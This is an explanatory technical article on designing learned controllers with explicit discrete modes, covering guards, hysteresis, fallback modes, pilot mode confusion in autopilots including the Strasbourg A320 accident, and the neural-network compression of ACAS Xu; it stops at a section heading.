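# Building explicit discrete modes into learned controllers

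## What it means to build modes into a learned controller

A controller is the rule that turns what a system observes and remembers into its next action. Engineers have long written controllers with named operating modes. For example, an autopilot climbs, holds its altitude or descends, and written conditions determine when it switches between them. In a learned controller, training produces the rule, usually by adjusting the weights of a neural network, and the resulting network has no named modes. It may behave as if it had some, but then somebody has to reconstruct them after training. A designer can instead decide before training that the controller will have a small set of modes, and leave the rest to training.

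### Policies, returns and policy classes

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, using a numerical score. The standard model of the task is the Markov decision process. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it by a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r$ for each such step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

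In reinforcement learning, a controller is called a policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, and it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from now on, $\sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 received ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

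Training never searches all possible policies. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri et al., 2025) describes a process in which somebody first picks a class of policies, and training then finds a good member of it. If the class is a network architecture, its members are the possible settings of the weights, and the result is a neural policy. If the class is every program that can be written in some small language, the result is a programmatic policy. Building in modes mostly means choosing a class whose members all have them.

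### A controller with modes

The definition in Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, has four ingredients: a finite set of modes, a starting mode, an in-mode controller $H_m$ for each mode $m$, and a transition rule. The in-mode controller maps an observation to an action. The transition rule consists of guards, one for each pair of modes, and the guard $G_m^{m'}$ maps an observation to a number. (They also name an end mode, at which the controller stops.) If the controller is in mode $m_n$ at step $n$ and observes $o_n$, then

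$$a_n = H_{m_n}(o_n), \qquad m_{n+1} = \begin{cases} \arg\max_{m} G_{m_n}^{m}(o_n) & \text{if that maximum is at least } 0, \\ m_n & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The current mode determines the action, and the guards leading out of that mode then determine the next mode. If no guard reaches zero, the controller stays in the same mode. If several do, the controller follows the one with the largest value, and a fixed ordering breaks ties, so there is always exactly one next mode.

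Their running example is a car parked between two stationary cars, which has to pull out into the adjacent lane without touching either. An action is a velocity and a steering angle. The training algorithm, in which the machine imitates a teacher that adapts to it, produced three working modes:

| Mode | Velocity | Steering | Guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m_1$, forward and left | 2.4 | 0.35 | to $m_2$ if $d_f \le 0.31$; to $m_3$ if $x \le -1.13$ |
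| $m_2$, back and right | −2.0 | −0.09 | to $m_1$ if $d_b \le 0.33$ |
| $m_3$, forward and right | 1.6 | −0.35 | to the end if $\theta \le 1.58$ |

Here $d_f$ and $d_b$ are the gaps to the cars in front and behind, $x$ is the car's sideways position and $\theta$ is its heading. (Rajabpour and colleagues redraw the machine with the first threshold at 0.30, but it works the same way.) The car starts in $m_1$ and drives forward and left until it almost reaches the car in front. It then backs up to the right until it almost reaches the car behind, and goes forward again. Each back-and-forth moves it further out. Once it is clear, $m_3$ straightens it in the lane.

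The state machine does not fix the number of shuttles, so the car can make more of them in a tighter space with the same three modes and thresholds. This is why Inala and colleagues wanted a state machine. They trained with the parked cars 12 to 13.5 metres apart and tested in tighter spaces, with the cars 11 to 12 metres apart.

When the car is in the middle of the space, with a gap of 0.6 at either end, and not yet far enough out to leave, no guard holds. The car goes forward at 2.4 in $m_1$ and backward at 2.0 in $m_2$. Since the observation is the same in both modes, no fixed rule from the present observation to an action could produce both actions. The mode is memory that stores which leg of the shuttle the car is on, a fact missing from the observation.

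A controller can also have memory without modes. Inala and colleagues had to give their neural baseline the previous observation as well as the current one before it did well on this task even in training. Two successive positions show which way the car is moving. Rajabpour and colleagues point out that the last action would also work, and that a plain decision tree given the last action could encode the whole back-and-forth. They use the last action this way in Karel, a grid world where an agent going up a staircase and an agent going down it can have identical surroundings. Explicit modes limit the memory to a few listed values, each with its own controller that a person can look up.

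Not every branch in a program is a mode, either. Rajabpour and colleagues print a learned program for a racing simulator that steers the engine speed towards 0.44 when the track-position reading is within 0.001 of zero, and towards 0.40 otherwise. The program chooses between these targets afresh at every step, using only the latest track-position reading, so the choice doesn't persist as a mode would. The parking controller, by contrast, can be in $m_2$ because of something that happened much earlier.

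### Which parts the designer writes

A designer can write the mode set, the transition rule, the in-mode controllers, and the training objective by hand, or leave them to learning. A designer can also specify part of one and leave the rest to an algorithm. Inala and colleagues fix the form of the guards, as comparisons of single observed quantities with thresholds, joined by "and" and "or", and let the algorithm choose the quantities and thresholds. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an older framework, programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning, in which the designer supplies a sketch that restricts the program's shape and a search completes it.

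The objective is on the list because it can also have stages. Normally the learner receives a reward but can't see the code that computes it. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the learner access to that code by writing it as a reward machine, a finite-state machine that reads events and issues rewards. For "deliver coffee to the office", one state covers the time before the agent has picked up the coffee and another covers the time after. The agent needs to move differently through the same corridor in each stage, so the policy has to take in the machine's state $u$ as well as the environment's state $s$. A controller whose policy takes in only $s$ has no modes, even though the reward has stages.

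In another family, ordinary discrete logic selects which of several neural networks runs, as in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In a further family, a higher-level policy chooses among options, which are sub-policies that each have a rule for where they may start and a rule for when they return control. In the table, "written" means a person wrote the part, "readable" means learning or search found it but left it as formulas or code, and "network" means it is in trained weights. The entries describe the typical case.

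| Family | Mode set | Transition rule | In-mode controllers | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | written | written | network | written, without stages |
| Reward machines | written | written, over detected events | network | written, stage by stage |
| Options | number written, content learned | network | network | written, without stages |
| Programmatic policies (state machines) | number limited in advance | readable | readable | written, without stages |

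Real systems can combine features from different rows. *Program Machine Policy* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) searches for a set of short programs that work well in sequence and makes each program a mode. It then trains a neural network to choose the next mode from the current one and the state of the environment. People can read the programs to see what each mode does, but the rule for switching is opaque because it is inside the network. It is therefore more useful to ask which parts of a controller are explicit than whether the whole controller is.

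### Design, distillation and extraction

All of this concerns design, in which the mode structure exists before training starts. Researchers also obtain readable machines from already trained networks, in two ways that the literature doesn't always distinguish.

Extraction builds a finite-state model of a network, and the network goes on running. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) defines extraction as the whole procedure that turns a recurrent network into a machine that is supposed to approximate its behaviour. How well the machine does so has to be measured. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) trained transformers to recognise formal languages, extracted a machine from each, and scored the machine with the transformer's own predictions as the ground truth. In one case, a large intermediate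 machine matched the transformer slightly better than the correct machine for the language did, as it should, since a faithful model of a network reproduces the network's mistakes.

An extracted state machine can reproduce a controller's actions faithfully, yet a reader may still draw the wrong conclusions about the reasons for them. Extraction usually ends by merging states until the machine is as small as possible, and Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that this can combine states with different meanings.

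Distillation trains a simpler controller to imitate the network and then runs the simpler controller in its place. The best-known example is VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018). Despite the word "extraction" in the title, VIPER is distillation in the sense used here. It trains a decision tree on the choices of a neural network. Trees of fewer than 1,000 nodes got perfect scores on a version of the video game Pong, on a simpler toy Pong and on balancing a pole on a cart. For the toy game, the researchers wrote the claim "the ball never gets past the paddle" as a logical formula and gave it to a solver, which found a starting position from which the tree loses. After they lengthened the paddle slightly, the solver proved the claim.

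The tree itself was playing, so that counterexample was a fault in the controller. If the tree had been a model extracted from a network that was still playing, the losing position might have been an error in the model alone, and the later proof would have covered the network only to the extent that the two agreed. When the distilled tree is the controller, disagreeing with the teacher may lower its reward, but a proof about the tree still holds.

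*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018), by Koul, Fern and Greydanus, is a border case. They take a trained recurrent network, whose memory is a vector of continuous numbers, and insert small modules that force the memory and the observation features through units with only the values −1, 0 and +1. The altered network can run as the controller, so its discrete memory drives the actions. They then log its behaviour and tabulate it as a Moore machine, a finite-state machine that attaches one action to each state (the parking machine has this form). For Pong, three memory states and ten distinct observations were enough for perfect play. Because the table comes from recorded runs, it has no entry for a combination of memory state and observation that never occurred in them.

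Koul and colleagues started from a trained network because they had tried to train networks with discrete memory from scratch on Atari games and could not get good ones. Anyone who builds modes into a controller from the start faces the same difficulty.

### The promised gain and the feared cost

The argument for explicit modes is that they make a controller easier to analyse, and the parking machine supports this. Inala and colleagues raised the steering angle in $m_1$ to its maximum of 0.5 and, separately, cut both gap thresholds to 0.1. Each time, the trajectories changed as one would expect from reading the machine. The researchers say there is no straightforward way to make such edits to a neural network, which seems right. The evidence is limited, though, because they developed the method themselves and the machine has only three modes.

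A policy can become too large to analyse easily. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that although one can always trace the rules that led a VIPER tree to an action, a person cannot work through a deep tree unaided. There is also no agreed measure of how easy a policy is to understand, as Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They rewrote several kinds of policy as plain step-by-step Python and measured the time to compute one action and the size of the program. Trees were simpler than small neural networks when measured by time, but the networks were sometimes simpler when measured by size. "Easier to analyse" is therefore incomplete without saying for whom and for what purpose, because a solver proving a property, an engineer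 changing a threshold and an operator at risk of mode confusion (a mistaken belief about which mode the system is in) need different things from the same machine.

The argument against building in modes is that the structure reduces performance and flexibility. Kohler and colleagues have the broadest evidence on performance, from about 40,000 small policies distilled from neural experts. On a lunar-landing task, they could simplify the policy up to a point without losing reward. The best compromise between simplicity and reward was a small network on that task and a tree on Pong. On the game Seaquest, which has 180 state variables, none of the small policies reached the score that counts as solving it. The loss in performance therefore depends on the task. None of these policies has modes, though, so the results apply more to small readable policies in general than to state machines.

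The evidence on flexibility comes from work on learned controllers with explicit modes. Inala and colleagues solved all their benchmarks with at most four modes, but they note that the number of possible transition structures grows exponentially with the number of modes, so a large machine would need a different algorithm. Lin and colleagues add that the controllers within each mode in that work can only be constants or simple proportional rules, and that training needs an accurate model of the environment. Lin and colleagues get richer behaviour by making every mode a whole program, but their transition rule cannot be read directly.

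## Choosing modes and transitions that operators can follow

The choice of modes comes first because the guards, in-mode controllers and displays depend on it. A good place to start is the procedure people already follow. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes three vertical modes in the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. In one, the aircraft climbs at a rate the pilot sets, such as 2,000 feet per minute. In another, it climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed at a set value. In the third, it holds its present altitude. Pilots do all of this when they fly by hand, so the modes match concepts they already have.

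Mode boundaries can also come from physics. A robot arm moving through free air can control its position, but once its hand touches a table, a small position error produces a large force, so the arm has to control force instead. Other boundaries come from the stages of a task, such as before and after picking up the coffee. Hazards add modes that the controller never enters in normal operation, such as one for driving without a working distance sensor.

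Modes found by an algorithm may not match any concept an operator has. The three modes of the parking machine are easy to name, but the algorithm selected them because they got the car out of its space. One of the machine's rules uses a sideways position of −1.13, which doesn't correspond to anything drivers are taught.

### How finely to divide

A designer needs separate modes where the same observation calls for different actions, as with the parking car in the middle of its space. They also make sense where the operator has to do or expect something different. The in-mode controller can handle other variation. For example, an autopilot can climb at 1,000 or 2,000 feet per minute in the same mode, with different targets.

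Each added mode increases the number of possible transitions. If every mode can lead to every other, three modes allow 6 transitions and ten allow 90. Independent settings multiply the number of combinations, so four vertical modes and one on/off function give eight.

People cope with a large mode set by ignoring much of it. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied the Boeing 737-300's flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its planned route. The system offered at least five ways to change altitude, and pilots became proficient in only some of the available modes. Sarter and Woods also explain in *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?* that this flexibility requires the operator to know more about the system, choose among its modes, and keep track of which one is active and what it is doing.

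Rushby suggests measuring the burden on operators by finding the simplest mental model with which they could track the machine. If even that model needs many states, the machine may be too complex for people to operate reliably. He sets no limit on the number of states, so the measure is better for comparing two designs than for approving one.

### Exactly one next mode

A transition rule should give exactly one next mode for every current mode and every observation. Write $g_m^{m'}(o)$ for the statement that the guard from mode $m$ to mode $m'$ holds at observation $o$, and count staying in $m$ as one of the possibilities. For every mode $m$ and every observation $o$, the guards must then satisfy

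$$\underbrace{\bigvee_{m'} g_m^{m'}(o)}_{\text{completeness}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\neg\left(g_m^{m'}(o) \wedge g_m^{m''}(o)\right) \text{ for all } m' \neq m''}_{\text{determinism}}.$$

Completeness means that at least one guard holds, and determinism means that no two hold together.

Transition rules can easily leave a reading with no mode or assign it two. Suppose a car has a cruising mode, which keeps a set speed, and a following mode, which keeps its distance from the car ahead. The designer writes that a cruising car keeps cruising if the gap is above 40 m and switches to following if the gap is below 40 m. A reading of exactly 40 m satisfies neither guard. If the designer then adds an emergency braking mode for gaps below 15 m, a reading of 10 m satisfies the guards for both following and braking. Changing "below 40 m" to "40 m or below" assigns the 40 m reading to following,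 and giving braking priority removes the overlap.

When guards compare readings with thresholds, a solver can search for an observation that satisfies no guard or more than one. If an exhaustive search finds none, every observation satisfies exactly one guard, including observations that no test drive produced.

Inala and colleagues' rule for the parking machine passes both checks by construction, because it breaks ties and stays in the current mode by default. A neural network that scores every mode and picks the one with the highest score also passes, as long as it has a way to break ties. A rule can therefore pass both checks and still choose a poor next mode.

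### Fallback modes

Suppose the invented car's distance sensor fails and returns the value computers use for "not a number". Every ordering comparison with that value is false, so no guard holds. If the default is to stay in the current mode, a cruising car keeps driving at its set speed with no information about the car ahead. The rule is dangerous even though it is complete and deterministic. The parking machine has a similar weakness. If its front-gap reading stuck at a large value, the car could keep driving forward in $m_1$ until it hit the car in front.

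It is safer to send unforeseen cases to a fallback mode that the designer has deliberately chosen. The guards for this fallback should take priority in every mode and be true when a reading is missing, physically impossible, or outside the range covered by the in-mode controllers' training. Checking each reading separately will still miss some new combinations of ordinary readings.

The right fallback action depends on the machine, since a car can slow down and stop but an aircraft in flight cannot. Handing control to a person works as a fallback only if that person can take over in time and knows what the machine was doing. If the controller leaves the fallback mode at the first good reading, a loose connection will make it switch in and out of that mode repeatedly. To prevent this, the designer can require several seconds of good readings, or a confirmation from the operator, before the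 controller leaves the mode.

### Hysteresis

A rule can pass both checks and still switch far too often. Take the invented car again, without the braking mode, and suppose that each distance reading is wrong by up to 1 m in either direction. With a single threshold, the car follows when the reading is 40 m or less and cruises when it is more. The true gap stays at exactly 40 m for six readings:

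| Reading (m) | Mode with one threshold at 40 m | Mode with a return threshold of 45 m |
|---|---|---|
| 40.6 | cruising | cruising |
| 39.7 | following | following |
| 40.3 | cruising | following |
| 39.5 | following | following |
| 40.8 | cruising | following |
| 39.9 | following | following |

With the single threshold, the car changes mode five times although nothing on the road has changed. If the sensor gives ten readings a second and its errors are independent and equally likely to be high or low, the car changes mode about five times a second. It keeps speeding up and slowing down, and no driver could follow the display.

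In the last column, the car still starts following at 40 m but returns to cruising only when the reading reaches 45 m. Using different thresholds for the two directions is called hysteresis. With errors of at most 1 m, the car can start following only if the true gap is 41 m or less, and it can return to cruising only if the true gap is 44 m or more. The true gap therefore has to grow by at least 3 m before the car can switch back. In general, this minimum increase is the width of the band between the thresholds minus twice the largest error.

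Real sensor noise often has no strict limit. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m, the worst case is a true gap of 42.5 m, in the middle of the band, where an error of 2.5 m is enough to cause a switch in either direction. With independent errors and ten readings a second, this happens about once every 16 seconds. Raising the return threshold to 48 m lengthens the worst-case interval to about 53 minutes, but the car then takes longer to speed up when the road clears. Averaging several readings would also help, but the car would respond more slowly when another car cuts in.

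Hysteresis does not prevent repeated switching if each mode's controller drives the car to the threshold for the other mode. Suppose the car starts following when the gap shrinks to 40 m and returns to cruising when it exceeds 45 m, but the following mode aims for 50 m. Even with a perfect sensor, the car drops back past 45 m, returns to cruising, catches up to 40 m and starts again. Aiming for 35 m avoids this cycle. In general, stability under switching depends on each mode's controller and the physics as well as the thresholds.

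Having two thresholds also makes the mode harder for the operator to follow. When the gap is between 40 and 45 m, the car may be in either mode, depending on what happened earlier. A driver who knows both thresholds and the exact gap still can't tell which mode the car is in, so the car has to display it.

### Whether pilots keep track of modes

Commercial aviation has the longest experience with displayed modes, and it shows that displaying a mode is not enough to ensure that operators can follow it. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA-hosted paper, attributes mode problems to operators misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and having difficulty with prediction.

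Sarter and Woods tested pilots' predictions in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Twenty airline pilots each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had considerable experience on the aircraft, and six were finishing their training for it. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. The researchers included events and questions to test what the pilots understood.

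Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine power automatically, pushes the throttle levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step. The other four included it, but one of them thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen without it.

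The pilots also had to predict which modes the display would show during the take-off run. Five named the two most important indications, twelve named only one, and three named neither. Only one pilot predicted the whole sequence. These questions tested knowledge and prediction, so they don't show how many pilots would have missed a mode change on the display in front of them.

Another part of the simulation comes closer to testing that. At about 3,000 feet on the final descent, the researchers switched off the glideslope signal, a radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Although the glideslope indications disappeared from a display the pilots were looking at, some took several minutes to realise anything was wrong. The researchers did not time the delays precisely, but they concluded that removing an indication may be a poor way to signal a problem.

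Experience helped prevent some mistakes. Five of the six pilots in training forgot at least once to engage the mode that would act on a new target, such as an altitude, after entering it. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots did so, once each. The experienced pilots still had gaps in their knowledge, and some participants were surprised by what they did not know. Asking operators to predict what the system will do in a specific situation is therefore a better test than asking whether they understand the modes.

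Eye tracking can show whether somebody looked at a mode display, but Mumaw and Billman warn in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that looking at an indication may not produce awareness or understanding of it. An operator may also know something without having looked at where it is displayed. A sound study of a displayed mode would therefore record what people look at, predict, and do, and compare the results with those from people who have no such display.

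All of these results come from trained professionals using hand-written automation. They are a reason to doubt that displaying a learned robot's mode will be enough for the people around it, but they can't show how large the problem is. A passenger in a self-driving car has much less training than a pilot, and may also have much less to do.

### The Strasbourg accident

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg at night. Eighty-seven people died and nine survived. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993), part of the official report, the aircraft began its descent at the correct distance from the airport but descended at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800.

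*Airbus A320-111*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, explains how two modes could have led to this. The pilot sets a rate of descent in feet per minute in vertical-speed mode, and an angle of descent in degrees in flight-path-angle mode. Both modes used the same knob and display window, and a button switched between them. The captain had briefed a descent of 3.3 degrees, which would appear as "−3.3", while a vertical speed of −3,300 feet per minute appeared as "−33". The two numbers looked very much alike, although the active mode was visible nearby.

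The Commission of Investigation found that the autopilot was "almost certainly" using vertical speed as its reference, but the investigators did not establish for certain that the crew had confused the modes. The Commission's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) rates as "quite probable" a group of explanations in which the crew forgot to change the mode, made the change badly, or set the wrong number. It rates a fault in the control unit as "very improbable". The FAA account uses stronger wording than the Commission, describing the mistaken choice of vertical speed as "highly probable".

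Other factors also contributed to the accident. The crew had changed their approach plan late and were concentrating on lining up with the runway. They communicated little and skipped required checks, and the aircraft had no system to warn them that the ground was close. The Commission of Investigation lists contributing factors in no order of importance, so it's impossible to tell from this accident how much the display alone mattered.

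The Commission of Investigation concluded that parts of the A320's cockpit design had contributed to the accident, even though certification authorities had put particular effort into evaluating the cockpit before approving it. Its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) criticises mode displays that use small groups of letters and numbers, because a pilot has to look straight at them and decode them. It calls for unambiguous units and for the target value to appear on the main flight display. After the accident, the control-unit display was changed to show all four digits of a vertical speed such as −3,300.

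Operators can misread a learned controller's display when a mode changes the meaning of a number. If "2" can mean a two-metre distance or a two-second delay, the display should show the unit next to the number, and the two settings should look different at a glance.

### Searching for surprises

Formal methods can find some confusing designs earlier than simulator studies and accident reports, which find them after they have been built. An analyst writes two finite-state machines, one for the automation and one for what an operator plausibly believes about it. A program then feeds both machines every possible sequence of events and looks for a point where their states don't match.

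Rushby demonstrates this with an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated DC-9 and MD-88 aircraft. One captain was cleared to climb to 5,000 feet and set that altitude, which armed the "capture" function that should stop the climb there. Near the target, the autopilot automatically entered a mode for levelling off smoothly and simultaneously disarmed capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This put the autopilot back into vertical-speed mode with capture disarmed, and the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. It levelled off at about 5,500 feet after the captain intervened.

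Rushby's model of the autopilot needs only the vertical mode $p$ and a variable $c$ that is true when capture is armed. The pilot's simpler model is one variable $b$, the belief that the aircraft will stop at the set altitude. According to this model, once capture is armed, it stays armed until the aircraft arrives or the pilot switches it off. The two models agree as long as

$$b = (c \;\text{ or }\; p = \text{levelling off}).$$

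A search program called Murφ tried the possible events in different orders and found a violation in 0.24 seconds:

| Event | Vertical mode $p$ | Capture armed $c$ | Pilot's belief $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | vertical speed | no | no |
| Pilot arms capture | vertical speed | yes | yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | levelling off | no | yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | vertical speed | no | yes |

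In the last row, the pilot expects the aircraft to stop, but it won't. The only sign on the display that this had become possible was that "ALT" disappeared from one window, which is another case of signalling by removing an indication.

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found the problem by a different method. Leveson kept a list of about 15 design features that tend to confuse operators, and analysts looked for them in a written specification. One is a mode change that the operator didn't command, such as the automatic change to levelling off. Leveson and Palmer proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches its target altitude and starts to hold it.

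When Rushby added that repair to his model, the search found a new surprise. If, during the climb, the pilot pressed the button for holding the current altitude, the repaired autopilot disarmed capture, while the pilot's model still had it armed. He fixed this, and the search found another. Pressing the capture button a second time while the aircraft was levelling off disarmed capture, but the aircraft kept levelling off. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode, and the search then finished without finding a disagreement, after exploring just seven states.

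This last result assumes the pilot knows that the button does nothing during levelling off, because Rushby's change blocks the button press in both machines. A real pilot who doesn't know this could press it, believe that capture was off, and be surprised. Pilots would have to learn this from training or a display.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that flips the pilot's belief at random, which produced many disagreements. He then added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed and had the pilot check it before every action. The pilot's belief was then correct after every action. The analysis can therefore test a display as well as a transition rule, though only for a pilot who looks at the display.

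Rushby acknowledges that he did not know whether his model matched the real autopilot, and that the method can't detect when an operator is overloaded or has recalled the wrong mental model. If the search finds no mismatches, that shows only that a simplified model of the machine agrees with one hypothetical operator's mental model. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals, and that the autopilot might need hysteresis to stop it from switching rapidly between modes.

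Other work starts from the display or from the wider organisation. Rushby cites a case from Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann in which pilots could not accurately predict the results of certain actions on an autopilot then in service. Paying closer attention does not help when the display omits a fact that determines the next mode. *System Theoretic Process Analysis for Identification of Sources of Mode Confusion* (Bishop, Harrington, Leveson and colleagues, 2023) uses a hazard analysis that covers people, software and organisations together. The analysis starts from the ways a wrong mental model can lead an operator to take a harmful action.

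### Why the comparison needs written modes

Rushby could run his search because the autopilot model had a short list of modes and a written rule for each switch between them. The formula that links the pilot's belief to the machine refers to those modes by name. An ordinary recurrent network has no list of modes to compare with what the operator believes. An engineer could search a finite-state model extracted from the network, but the result would be only as reliable as the extraction.

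However, the whole controller doesn't have to be readable. Rushby modelled only the transitions between modes, leaving out how the aircraft flies within each one. The same analysis would work on a controller with a neural network inside every mode, as long as the transition rule is written down. It would show where operators could be confused about which mode is active, but not where the network's behavior within that mode could surprise them.

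The analysis is harder when a network also chooses the next mode, as in the work of Lin and colleagues. The modes have names, so an analyst can still write down what the operator believes about them. Without a written rule for the switches, the analyst could let the model change to any mode at any time. That would cover everything the network might do, but it would also include many switches that never happen, so the search would turn up surprises that no operator will encounter. To get a useful answer, the analyst would have to prove limits on the network's switching or put written guards around it.

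## Keeping the discrete logic outside the networks in ACAS Xu

The neural network version of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has explicitly written modes but no written guards, the conditions for switching between modes. It stores the last advisory it issued, and ordinary code uses that advisory to select a neural network, whose output determines the next advisory. Researchers developed the networks as a smaller replacement for the large lookup tables used in the standard version.

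The horizontal part of the system issues one of five advisories about once a second. "Clear of conflict" means no avoiding turn is needed. The other four are weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right turns, where a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

### From seven numbers to an advisory

The logic describes an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder, by seven variables:

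| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\rho$ | distance to the intruder |
| $\theta$ | direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading |
| $\psi$ | heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading |
| $v_{own}$ | the aircraft's own speed |
| $v_{int}$ | the intruder's speed |
| $\tau$ | time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation |
| $a_{prev}$ | previous advisory |

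The first five describe the encounter from above, and $\tau$ adds the vertical dimension. Of the seven, only the previous advisory comes from the controller's own past decisions.

Long before any flight, a computer calculates the expected cost of each advisory in each state. Collisions cost a great deal, and unnecessary alerts cost something too. The method is dynamic programming, which works out the cost of an advisory from the costs of the states it can lead to:

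$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of issuing advisory $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows. Taking the minimum means assuming that the system issues the best advisory at every later step. Since the next state includes $a$ as its previous advisory, the costs can penalize advising a left turn and then immediately a right turn.

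The computer can do this only for a finite grid of states. In the version that Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, the grid has 10 values of $\tau$, 12 of each speed, 41 of distance and 39 of each angle. There is a separate table for each previous advisory, and each table covers

$$10 \times 12 \times 12 \times 41 \times 39 \times 39 = 89{,}799{,}840$$

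states, with five costs for each one.

In flight, the system selects the table for the previous advisory, finds the grid point nearest to the measured state, and reads the five costs. It issues the advisory with the lowest cost and stores it as the previous advisory for the next second. Because the sensors are imperfect, the full system weights several possible states $s_i$ by $b_i$ and chooses the advisory $a$ that minimises $\sum_i b_i\, Q(s_i, a)$. It therefore needs all five costs, even though it issues only one advisory.

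### Compressing the table

The original calculation produced a table of costs that took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers removed grid points where the costs changed smoothly, which made the table 180 times smaller. At over 2 GB, it was still too large for certified aircraft computers, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to reproduce the reduced table, with the seven variables as input and five costs as output. The table held 600 million numbers, one for each combination of 120 million states and five advisories. The network had about 600,000 parameters and needed 2.4 MB, a thousandfold reduction in storage.

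Such a network is usually trained to minimise the squared error in its predicted scores, but a small error can change which advisory has the lowest score and is therefore chosen. Suppose the correct scores are 10.0 for a left turn and 10.4 for a right turn. Predictions of 10.3 and 10.2 reverse the order, so the aircraft turns the wrong way. Predictions of 9.7 and 10.6 have the same squared errors, 0.09 and 0.04, but keep the order.

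Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which gives a larger penalty to errors that could change which advisory has the lowest cost. It penalises overestimating the cost of the best advisory more than underestimating it, and does the opposite for the other four. The extra factor is four times as large for the best advisory, to balance the four others. The network matched the table's turning advisories 90–94% of the time with this loss, compared with 72–74% with ordinary squared error.

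They then compared the table and the network in 1.5 million simulated encounters with noisy sensors. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.55 in 10,000 with the table and 1.27 in 10,000 with the network, which also issued slightly fewer alerts and reversed its turns slightly less often. The network can outperform the table it copies because its costs vary smoothly between grid points, while the table's advisories jump from one point to the next. In one encounter, the network started a left turn earlier than the table and avoided a collision that the table did not. The simulations concentrated on near misses, so Julian and colleagues caution that the network may not issue fewer alerts in ordinary traffic.

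The network was much better at preserving the best advisory than the full ranking. Its best advisory differed from the table's in about 2% of states, but its top two differed in about 24%. Ranking errors matter when the system adds up costs from several possible states, because the second-best advisory for one state can be the best overall.

Decision trees did worse than the networks, although people can trace them by hand. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) found that trees of up to 100 MB gave a different advisory than the table did in more than 6% of states.

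### Forty-five small networks

The single network was small, but in the 2018 study it took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup. The system may have to handle 30 intruders, with several possible states for each, within one second.

Julian and colleagues solved this by dividing the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of $\tau$, and training a separate network on each part. Only one network has to run for any given state, and each could be about 50 times smaller than the original. The resulting system was 3% faster than the table. The division into networks makes part of the controller's logic explicit, but its purpose was to save time, not to make the controller easier to understand.

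In the version that later researchers have used most, each network has 5 inputs, 6 hidden layers of 50 units, and 5 outputs. The inputs are the two angles, the two speeds and the distance, since the previous advisory and $\tau$ have already determined which network runs. Every unit has one weight for each incoming connection and one additional number, its bias. The number of parameters is

$$\underbrace{(5 \cdot 50 + 50)}_{\text{first hidden layer}} + \underbrace{5\,(50 \cdot 50 + 50)}_{\text{other hidden layers}} + \underbrace{(50 \cdot 5 + 5)}_{\text{outputs}} = 13{,}305.$$

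At four bytes per parameter, a network takes up about 53 KB, and all 45 take up about 2.4 MB. (The networks in the 2018 paper are slightly smaller, with 45 units per layer.)

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, de Grancey and colleagues, 2021) gives the size of the 45 networks as 150 MB, but later slides by Pagetti (2023), one of its co-authors, give 3 MB. The arithmetic supports the smaller figure.

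### What is written and what is learned

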